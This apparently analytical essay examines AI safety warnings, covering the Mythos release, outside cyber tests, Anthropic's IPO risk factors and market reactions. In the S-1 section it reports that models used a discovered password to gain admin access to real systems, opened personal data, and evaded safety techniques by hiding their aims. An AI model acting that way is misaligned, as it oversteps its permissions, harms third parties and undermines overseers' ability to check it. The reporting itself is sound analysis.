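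Rivals and critics were less impressed than the Treasury. Sam Altman made his remark about "fear-based marketing" on a podcast with the journalist Ashlee Vance. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him calling the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing" and saying OpenAI would err towards giving more people access. Altman ran OpenAI for most of GPT-2's staged release, and in 2026 he was competing with Anthropic for customers.

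His bomb-shelter comparison is partly fair. Anthropic planned to eventually charge for Mythos, at more than twice the price of the similar model it sold to the public in June. But the $100 million he gave as the price of a shelter was also the value of the usage Anthropic was giving away first. The comparison also depends on the seller controlling the bomb, and Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have models like Mythos whatever it did.

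Some people without a competing product accepted the restriction. Simon Willison, an independent developer, wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Gary Marcus thought the danger was probably smaller than Anthropic claimed. His *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a friend in cybersecurity who suspected the report was "overhyped", since Anthropic was praising a model that nobody else could evaluate.

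Critics also objected that Anthropic had not said how many false positives (reported flaws that don't exist) the model produced. Thousands of reports are much less impressive if most are wrong, and somebody has to check each one. Carlini and colleagues had offered only partial answers. They had found no false positives in one widely used video program, where a tool automatically confirms every crash. Contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports had agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

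Anthropic's first progress report, in May, gave fuller figures. Mythos had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source software as serious, and reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. About 9% were not real, another 28% were real but less serious than the model had estimated, and 62% deserved the rating. The false-positive rate was low, but the critics had been right to ask, because the April figure of 89% had made the model seem better at judging severity than it was.

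### What outside tests showed

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran the first detailed outside test. According to its paper *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thought would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

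The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version later completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

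Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the most careful answer to the sceptics. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of that trend. People who had called the two models equal were often comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, or using tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

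Epoch AI was much less sure about flaw-finding. In May, the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But those organisations had also begun searching much harder, with up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined, received reports of one minor flaw and four false positives from Mythos.

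The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) and said it was simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's evidence doesn't refute that claim, though it does show that Mythos has a clear advantage in exploiting flaws. Schneier also found it odd that developers had patched so few of the flaws. By late May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious ones that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said this was because many reports were recent and the volunteers who maintain open-source software were overwhelmed. Some had asked it to slow down.

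On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with separate AI systems that detect questions about hacking, the capability Anthropic had warned about, and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic offered the version without these systems only to approved security organisations.

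### Did the predicted harm arrive?

By November 2026, the year's count of published software flaws had passed 100,000, more than double the total for all of 2025, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*. But the number flagged for urgent patching, because attackers were already exploiting them or probably would, had hardly grown. The records don't show which flaws AI found. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to Hendrix and Faler.

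Then, within six days in November, Microsoft's office software went down, American aviation authorities grounded every flight in the country, customers of two large banks couldn't reach their money and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) failed. Officials denied that the outages were an attack, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that patching flaws can itself cause short-term disruption. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) relays a report that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress the outages came from attempts to fix weaknesses AI had identified. That report relied on three anonymous sources, and some of the official explanations have little to do with AI. The aviation authorities, for example, blamed a contractor replacing copper wiring.

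If the report is right, some of the harm came from the rush to prevent harm. Carlini and colleagues had predicted in April that the transition "may be tumultuous", which could describe either a week of outages caused by hurried patches or a wave of attacks. Slashdot's *More Cyberattacks. But Will They Force Us To Better Secure Our Systems?* (2026) quotes CBS News on a series of attacks on US government agencies that month, but does not connect them to Mythos.

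### How to score a warning

A fair assessment should start with whether the models had the capabilities the companies claimed. GPT-2 could write convincing text, and Mythos was well ahead of other models at exploiting software flaws, so both companies were right on this point, although Anthropic's claim about finding flaws is less well supported. Capability was the easiest part to check because outsiders could test the models.

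It is harder to say whether the predicted harm occurred, because neither company described it precisely. OpenAI named several kinds of misuse but didn't say how much of each to expect, or by when. Anthropic wrote that the fallout "could be severe", which no outcome can contradict. Anthropic could instead have predicted that, if someone released such a model without safeguards, the number of software flaws attackers were exploiting would double within a year. Anyone could have checked that prediction against the US government's public list of those flaws.

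Anthropic did better with its smaller predictions. It said that other developers would soon match Mythos, and GPT-5.5 came fairly close within about two months. This is slightly awkward for the company, because withholding one model benefits the world less if competitors catch up sooner.

Withholding GPT-2 in early 2019 lost OpenAI some goodwill among researchers but hardly any sales, because it had no commercial product. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model, which could have been worth a great deal, though only Anthropic knows the actual figure. It may have given up fewer sales than it appears if it lacked the computers to serve everyone in April. In June it limited subscribers' access to Fable 5 because capacity was short. The free usage also cost Anthropic less than the advertised $100 million, because that figure is based on the price to customers.

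### Why a quiet outcome proves little

If a company withholds a model and a year passes without attacks, the warning may have been false or the precaution may have worked. The quiet year is weak evidence about which, and the better the precaution works, the weaker that evidence is. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous model would lead to a serious wave of attacks 60% of the time if released freely and 10% of the time if withheld, and that a harmless model never would. Someone who at first thinks the model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless should, after a year without attacks, put the chance that it was dangerous at 29% if the company released it freely and 47% if the company withheld it.

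One way to check whether withholding a model prevented harm is to find a similar model that was released without the precaution. GPT-2 offers a reasonable comparison because OpenAI eventually released the full model and still reported no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that the delay had not been preventing a surge of fake news, which may have required a better model to produce.

The comparison is weaker for Mythos. Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 went on sale without a catastrophe, but it was worse than Mythos at exploiting flaws, and by then defenders had spent weeks using Mythos to repair their software. Epoch AI thought that if Mythos's abilities became widely available, developers would probably have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Fable 5's release didn't test that prediction because its hacking abilities were blocked.

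### Did GPT-2 make later warnings less credible?

Critics of Mythos remembered earlier warnings. *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) quotes Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who wrote that "too dangerous to release" is "a move the industry has pulled before". The critics have some reason to make the connection, since Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI in 2019 and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the memory of GPT-2 changed what people believed in 2026. A simple experiment could test this by reminding half of a group about GPT-2 before showing everyone the Mythos announcement. The limited evidence suggests that the people with most at stake took the announcement seriously despite GPT-2. The Treasury called in the bankers the same day, and dozens of companies and other organisations began searching their own code. They could also test the model, so they had less need to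 rely on Anthropic's reputation. The general public could not test it, so any damage GPT-2 did to the credibility of later warnings would more likely be found there. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models again in November 2026, which gives researchers another case to study.

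## What do companies tell investors about the danger?

Most investors, like the general public, can't test an unreleased AI model. But when a company first sells its shares, American law lets the buyers sue if its S-1 misled them. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, about seven weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, so outsiders can compare what the company told investors with what its own people had just told the public.

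### What the law requires

US securities law requires honest disclosure and leaves buyers to judge the business. A company may sell shares in a dangerous or unprofitable venture if it describes the venture accurately. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover, in standard wording, that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", the part of the filing that goes to investors.

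The filing must include a section on risk factors, which are the material reasons the investment is speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The test concerns harm to the investment. If a company's AI model hurts other people, lawsuits, new rules or lost customers could cost the company money, so it discloses that risk.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a company's registration statement misstates a material fact or is misleading because of an omission. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defence. Its directors, the officers who sign the registration statement and the banks that underwrite the sale are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated properly and had good reason to believe it was accurate.

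This encourages lawyers to include everything. Investors paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares in November, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). If the price had then halved after a kind of accident the company had failed to mention, they might have claimed about $40 billion. A 1% chance of losing such a case would be an expected cost of $400 million, whereas a paragraph of warning costs almost nothing. Specific warnings can also protect optimistic forecasts elsewhere in the document, because courts read the two together. In 2020 the SEC tried to discourage padding by requiring a short summary whenever the risk factors run past 15 pages, but Anthropic's still ran past 90.

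A company that lies in an S-1 risks having to pay investors mainly when the lie makes its shares look more valuable than they are. A buyer who sues must have lost money because the shares were worth less than the document implied, and exaggerating a danger normally makes shares look less valuable. An assurance in an S-1 that a model was safe would therefore be better evidence than a warning that it might be dangerous.

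Companies can be sued for misleading investors about what has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for telling them that its risks had not materially changed when it already knew of a flaw exposing users' data. A company that has had an accident can't safely describe accidents as something that might happen. A company also can't safely invent an accident that makes its models look more capable than they are, since that could inflate the share price.

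### What a company may say outside the filing

Securities law also restricts publicity. Before a company files its S-1, it generally may not offer the shares to the public, and the SEC treats almost any publicity that could stir up interest in them as an offer. When Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, it published only a bare notice, which cited the rule that permits such notices. After the public filing, executives may pitch the shares to investors in person, but written offers must generally take the form of a prospectus. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's offering. Google responded by reprinting the interview in its prospectus, where the usual liability applied.

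These limits, known as the quiet period, still allow a company to discuss AI safety and to keep publishing ordinary factual information about its business. The rules also protect most statements made more than 30 days before the public filing, provided they don't mention the offering. In mid-September, about six weeks before Anthropic filed, Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling for the industry to pace frontier development. If Serazio is right that such warnings are a sales pitch, they could create legal risk for a company planning an offering.

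### What Anthropic told investors

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. But length is a poor measure of how dangerous a company thinks its product is. Meta's filing dates from 2012, when the company was called Facebook, and Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words.

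The wording of Anthropic's SEC filing is more unusual than its length. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the central sentence. "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", Anthropic wrote, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build and run it without appropriate safeguards. Elsewhere the company conceded that its existing safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour are "incomplete" and that people have already got around them. Anthropic therefore cannot promise investors the safeguards that, by its own account, are needed to avoid a catastrophe.

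Anthropic has told investors that its models are becoming harder to check. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company admits its models now get around some safety techniques more easily than before, sometimes by hiding what they are trying to do. Anthropic's ability to measure whether the models share its aims "may decline as a result". The models also write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work designed to detect it. Anthropic added that losses from a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

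Anthropic also disclosed incidents that had already happened. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had discovered to gain an administrator's powers, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. It also stated that its most capable models have "demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. These disclosures deserve more weight than the sentence about extinction because they describe events and test results, and investors would be entitled to sue if those descriptions turned out to be false.

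Anthropic usually ends a warning by explaining how the harm would affect its own finances. If its models improve faster than its safety measures, this could lead to accidents, regulation and a damaged reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". A serious accident at another company could also hurt Anthropic's business by turning the public against the whole industry.

Anthropic lists its own warnings about AI among the risks to its business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said its positions on safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively or refuse visas to its staff. Anthropic said it expected to continue its political advocacy anyway.

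Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its warnings might cost them money, which bears on the accusation that such warnings are simply good for business. Lawyers tend to list every conceivable loss, so the disclosure doesn't show that the expected cost is large. But Anthropic had already incurred some of it, including from a court fight with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models.

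In a draft IPO prospectus that Reuters obtained in September, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, but also said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It didn't disclose how much it was spending on safety research. The only figure came from a separate statement that month, in which Anthropic said that safety had taken about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week.

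Anthropic amended its public filing on 2 November, a week after making it, mainly to add third-quarter results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, also found new language about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on when to strengthen safeguards or slow down. Anthropic now said it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. An investor could read this as a danger or as excellent news about the product.

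### The same danger, told twice

The September statements were blunter. Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Hubinger publicly backed him but stressed that the risk from current models was low. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

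| | In public | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| Who believes it? | Hubinger: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" | "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" |
| Why do new models keep coming? | Coxon: "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" | A "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (September draft) |
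| How likely is catastrophe? | Hubinger: above 10% within a decade. Amodei: 10% to 25% | AI "could" pose existential risks |

The first pair differs in who holds the belief. Hubinger says "we", while Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company have concerns, without saying whether the company shares them. Companies have a legal reason to write this way, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that they can be liable for an opinion in a registration statement if they don't sincerely hold it. If Anthropic had written "We believe AI could kill all humans", people could have asked whether its directors really believed that. Anthropic's actual sentence is true as long as somebody raised the concern, and Hubinger had done so in front of millions of people.

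In the second pair, Coxon and Anthropic describe much the same behaviour. He presents it as a reckless choice, while the company presents it as necessary to stay in business. Neither quotation shows how free Anthropic is to slow down.

The passages reporters quoted from the filing don't give a probability of catastrophe, but investors could easily find Amodei's figure elsewhere, and it might not have changed their decision. If a purely financial investor accepted a 10% chance of extinction and expected the business to do equally well in every other future, the expected value of a share would fall by at most 10%. Doubts about next year's revenue can easily matter more. Extinction would also leave nobody to sue the company, so fear of lawsuits better explains the warnings about smaller disasters than the warning about extinction.

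A more likely explanation for the extinction warning in Anthropic's S-1 is that the company had already given it so often in public. The SEC's staff review these documents and can ask why a company tells the press one thing and investors another. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly put the risk at 10% to 25%, so leaving extinction out would have looked odd. If so, the S-1 warning partly repeats the earlier ones, and we shouldn't count it as additional evidence that the danger is real.

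The contrast in tone also depends on whose public statements we choose. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticised people who had discussed AI risk in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and he asked for a sober, pragmatic discussion. He also wrote that we are "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". That is more direct than the S-1, but much closer to it in tone than Coxon's post is. By September he was more specific, warning, as Ortutay recalls, that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

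### Extreme or evasive?

Most reporters thought the filing extraordinary. Mills said it contained "the wildest IPO risk factors in history", and Nolan used almost the same words. Reuters was more careful and wrote that few companies, if any, had suggested to investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and takes the danger of extinction seriously, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). After reading the filing closely, he thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. He also thinks it understates its willingness to pay for safety.

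The two readings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The reporters compared Anthropic's S-1 with the filings of other companies that have gone public, and it is extreme by that standard, though Mills's claim about all of history rests on a chart of selected technology companies. Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's own people say, and it is mild next to Hubinger's statements.

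Mowshowitz's complaint about the grammar is fair when the subject is extinction, but Anthropic can be direct about lesser disasters. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, found a passage on page 186, well outside the risk factors, where the company says in its own voice that misaligned AI could corrupt institutions' decisions and cause large-scale harm through actions "not visible or understandable to their users and operators". Carpenter, a blogger who dislikes corporate prose, nevertheless thought most of the document read like the work of defence lawyers.

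In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic said little about the risks to anyone other than investors. He argues that AI needs a second prospectus for those risks. This would require a new law or a company willing to publish one voluntarily, because the existing rules require companies to disclose only the risks to the investment.

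Anthropic was mostly consistent in what it told lawmakers and investors. It told investors about extinction, misbehaving models and inadequate safeguards, in a document that lawmakers could also read, rather than assuring them that its models were safe. But it changed the emphasis, so the complaint that it softened the message for investors is partly justified.

Consistency doesn't show that a company is sincere, though. The cover of the S-1 lists the law firms Wilson Sonsini and Freshfields, along with Anthropic's own lawyers, and we can't infer what any one person believes from text that so many people have negotiated. A cynical company with good lawyers would have filed something very similar, since its earlier public warnings would have left it little choice. A frightened company would have too, if its lawyers had deleted the passages that expressed fear.

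### What other companies disclose

OpenAI announced its own preliminary filing in June, but such an announcement contains no risk factors to compare. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) imagined the risk factors that lawyers for both companies might write. One joke was that staff might quit if the company stopped letting them "scare the hell out of everyone on a random Tuesday". Anthropic did give investors a similar warning, that its executives' public statements had attracted political criticism.

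SpaceX is a useful but imperfect comparison, because most of its business is rockets and satellites. It warned investors that Grok, xAI's chatbot, might produce "nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", which could cause a backlash among users or advertisers. Gizmodo found no sign that the company had warned of opposition to AI itself. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but his alarm about AI did not lead to a risk section like Anthropic's. The companies' different businesses or lawyers might explain this, or Musk may have changed his mind, but we can't tell which from the documents alone.

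*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies publicly acknowledge no AI risk (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). Among the 100 largest, the figure is 32%.

The researchers studied 200 companies: the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They weighted the random group to stand for all 900. For the overall figure to be 62%, about 65% of the random group must have been silent. The researchers searched each company's website, used an AI agent to look for more documents, and emailed the companies to ask for corrections, though only 16 replied. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model checked passages that mentioned AI against a list of 24 risks, and people reviewed every classification.

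A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. This low bar makes the silence more striking. But some of the silent companies may have little to do with AI, and others may manage the risks without writing about them. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company can also disclose a risk as a formality and do nothing about it.

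The companies that acknowledged risks tended to name familiar ones, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Almost none mentioned the concentration of power or a race to release AI at the expense of safety, which a panel of 272 experts had rated among the most severe risks. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The 200 companies can't include many such developers, so the 15% figure might have been noticeably different if one or two more had acknowledged it.

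Anthropic and OpenAI are missing from the study because neither had listed its shares when the researchers drew their sample. Anthropic would have scored unusually well, because it told investors about the risks of misaligned models, AI concentrating power and wealth, and competition pushing capabilities ahead of safety. A developer that leaves misalignment out of its public documents may have good reason to think the problem is minor, or it may prefer that customers and shareholders not think about it. Saying nothing is at least as convenient for such a company as warning about the danger is for Anthropic, and it draws far fewer accusations of marketing.

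## Do warnings bring in money?

In the week that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, an Axios reporter asked people in finance whether they cared about the AI apocalypse (Peck, 2026, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*). Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the financial research company S&P, said "No" and added that whether a company might end civilisation "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings".

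Mandeep Singh, who runs technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, also thought investors cared mostly about revenue. But Peck describes how the danger could help. If AI models were powerful enough to threaten everyone, companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves, and spending that used to be optional would become necessary. Singh added that this kind of publicity is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the series of meetings at which a company pitches its shares.

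Some investors saw a threat to their money instead. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said they feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company, leaving other shareholders with less. The fear was reasonable, because the US government had taken about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. DMNews reported that after Coxon resigned, David Sacks said Anthropic's IPO "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, worried more about ordinary failures, such as the flawed software update that wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's market value.

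The argument about necessary spending applies only to dangers that customers can buy protection against, which include AI-run hacking but not extinction. A warning about cyberattacks therefore seems more likely to bring in money than one about extinction. But the money may not go to the company that gave the warning, because a bank worried about hacking might buy protection from a security firm or a rival laboratory.

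Four people's comments to a reporter are also weak evidence of how investors behave. Someone who bought shares because the technology sounded thrilling would probably still talk about revenue to the reporter. We have to look at what investors paid to find out whether warnings bring in money.

### A record share sale

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026, according to DMNews, which cites the company's pricing filing. The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price was above Anthropic's target range of $70 to $78. The shares opened at $111.50, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above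 IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

A company told investors that its technology might threaten humanity, and they paid $83 a share, more than it had asked. Nobody knows whether the warning helped, because nobody knows what they would have paid without it. The danger may have attracted investors, or they may have bought despite it and would otherwise have paid, say, $95.

The high price has simpler explanations. In *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*, Compton (2026) credits strong demand for Anthropic's Claude models and its programming tool, Claude Code. The first-day gain needs no special explanation. American IPOs since 1980 have risen by almost a fifth on their first day on average, according to the economist Jay Ritter, because banks usually set the offer price a little low.

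A rough check is to compare Anthropic's value with its revenue. In May, private investors valued the company at $965 billion, when its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to Stock Analysis' *Anthropic Stock*. That is about $20.50 for each dollar of annual revenue. The offer price in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Annual revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, so investors were paying about $18.50 for each dollar.

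The warnings of June, Amodei's September essay, Coxon's resignation and the S-1 itself all came between those two dates. If they had persuaded investors to pay extra for a dangerous technology, we might expect the ratio to have risen, but it fell slightly. This doesn't rule out a small premium, because the ratio tends to fall as a company grows, and American share indexes were at seven-month lows on the day of the sale, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Still, revenue growth is enough to account for the whole increase in Anthropic's value.

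### How an event study works

Economists have a standard method for measuring how investors react to a piece of news. An event study compares what a share did on the day with what it would probably have done anyway. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Beta is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. Alpha is its usual daily drift when the market doesn't move. Suppose a share has a beta of 1.5 and an alpha of zero. If the market rises 2%, we would expect the share to rise 3%. If it actually rises 5%, the abnormal return is the remaining 2%, which the news might explain.

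To estimate alpha and beta, researchers usually take between 100 and 250 trading days before the event, plot the share's daily returns against the market's, and fit a straight line. Beta is the slope of the line, and alpha is its height where the market's return is zero. The scatter of the points around the line shows how much the share moves on ordinary days independently of the market. A 2% abnormal return is unusual for a share that normally stays within half a percent of the line, but not for one that often strays by 5%.

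The method also assumes that investors didn't know the news beforehand and that nothing else important happened to the company at the same time.

### The delay of 30 November

Anthropic provided a test eleven days after it listed its shares. On Monday 30 November, Amodei published an essay announcing that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the news online by 9:07 a.m. in New York, before the market opened at 9:30.

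Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% when the company said its next model would be late, while the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). We might have expected the shares to fall, since the company depends on releasing new models. They closed at $106.45, the highest close since the listing, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

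Nobody knows Anthropic's beta, but the exact figure hardly matters here because the market rose only 1.45% that day. With an alpha of zero and a beta of 1, the abnormal return is 15.86 − 1.45, or about 14.4%. With a beta of 2, it is about 13.0%. Beta would have to be about 11 for the market to explain the whole rise, which is implausibly high for a company like this.

The share's lack of trading history makes it hard to judge whether a 14% gain is unusual for it. The table shows all the data that was available.

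| Trading day (November 2026) | Closing price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 19 | $97.17 | +17% from the offer price |
| Friday 20 | about $86 | −11% |
| Monday 23 | about $88 | +2% |
| Tuesday 24 | $81.91 | −6.5% |
| Wednesday 25 | about $83 | +1% |
| Friday 27 | about $92 | +11% |
| Monday 30 | $106.45 | +15.9% |

The 20 November figure is the price the shares hovered around during the day, according to *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (Nolan, 2026). The other approximate prices follow from percentage changes that reporters gave, including those in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026).

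Before the announcement there were only five changes from one close to the next. A trend line fitted to them is nearly worthless, because one unusual day can tilt it either way. Their standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is between 8 and 9 percentage points. With so few observations, a one-day rise would have to be about 25% for the usual statistical test to rule out chance. Anthropic's rise was large, but the shares had gained 11% the trading day before without any announcement of a delay. On 24 November they had fallen by as much as 13% during the day, and the cause wasn't clear, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026).

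The price also kept climbing long after the essay was out. The shares opened at $96.63, about 5% above Friday's close, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026). They were up 9% by 9:47 a.m. and 11% by early afternoon, so more than half of the day's gain came after the opening. Some investors may have needed hours to assess the long essay, but they may also have been reacting to something else.

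Investors had other news to react to besides the delay. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), did not mention the delay. It attributed the rise to rumours that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations and to a forecast by the analyst Jeff Pu that annualised revenue would grow about 10% that month. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown. A German report, *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), suggests that Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 could help the shares further. Funds that track the index will have to buy the shares, and other investors may have bought ahead of them.

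Even the essay contained several pieces of news: a warning of the danger, the delay, a plan to move more than 100 employees from building models to safety work, and a request that Congress mandate testing and limit the use of AI models to build better ones. An investor might welcome the warning as a sign of a powerful model, dislike the delay because it would cost sales, and like the proposed rules because they would slow Anthropic's rivals.

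The share price shows only the sum of these reactions. A 14% gain could combine a 10% rise from the warning, a 3% fall from the delay and a 7% rise from the revenue rumours. It could also combine no reaction to the warning, a 2% fall from the delay and a 16% rise from the rumours. Researchers cannot separate these effects using one event. They would need many warnings without delays and delays without warnings, which is possible now that Anthropic's shares trade every day.

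The 30 November rise suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to do the company serious harm. If they had, a gain of this size would be surprising, even with good rumours about revenue. The delay seems to have cost shareholders little, so it may be only weak evidence of the company's sincerity.

### AI risk in the prices of bonds and shares

Using more events helps, but the answer still isn't obvious. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied how long-term US bond yields, the interest rates investors earn on bonds, changed around the release of 47 AI models between late 2022 and 2025. The idea is that people have less reason to save if they expect either vast wealth or extinction. If a new model made investors expect one of these, they would demand more interest to lend money for decades, and yields would rise.

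Earlier work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found the reverse. Yields fell around model releases, most of them closed, by a total of about 1.5 percentage points over 2023 and 2024. Taken literally, this result means that investors became less inclined to expect either paradise or doom as AI improved. Björkegren added more open-weight models and found that yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around a typical closed release but rose by about the same amount around an open one. The effect over all 47 releases was close to zero.

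Open and closed models use much the same technology, so it would be odd if only one kind made investors expect the end of the world. Björkegren offers other explanations, such as beliefs about who will profit from AI, or release dates that happened to coincide with other financial news. The method also can't distinguish expectations of doom from expectations of bliss, since both would push yields the same way. And it measures the response to new models, so studying the effect of warnings would require repeating the analysis with the dates of warnings.

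Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, asks whether investors demand a higher return for owning shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk. If they do, economists say the risk is priced.

Shen collected all 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained both a term for AI and a word for risk, such as "threat" or "crisis". A statistical program sorted them into 18 topics based on which words tended to appear together. Shen dropped four topics that had little to do with AI risk and matched the other 14, by similarity of wording, to a list of seven kinds of AI risk compiled by researchers at MIT.

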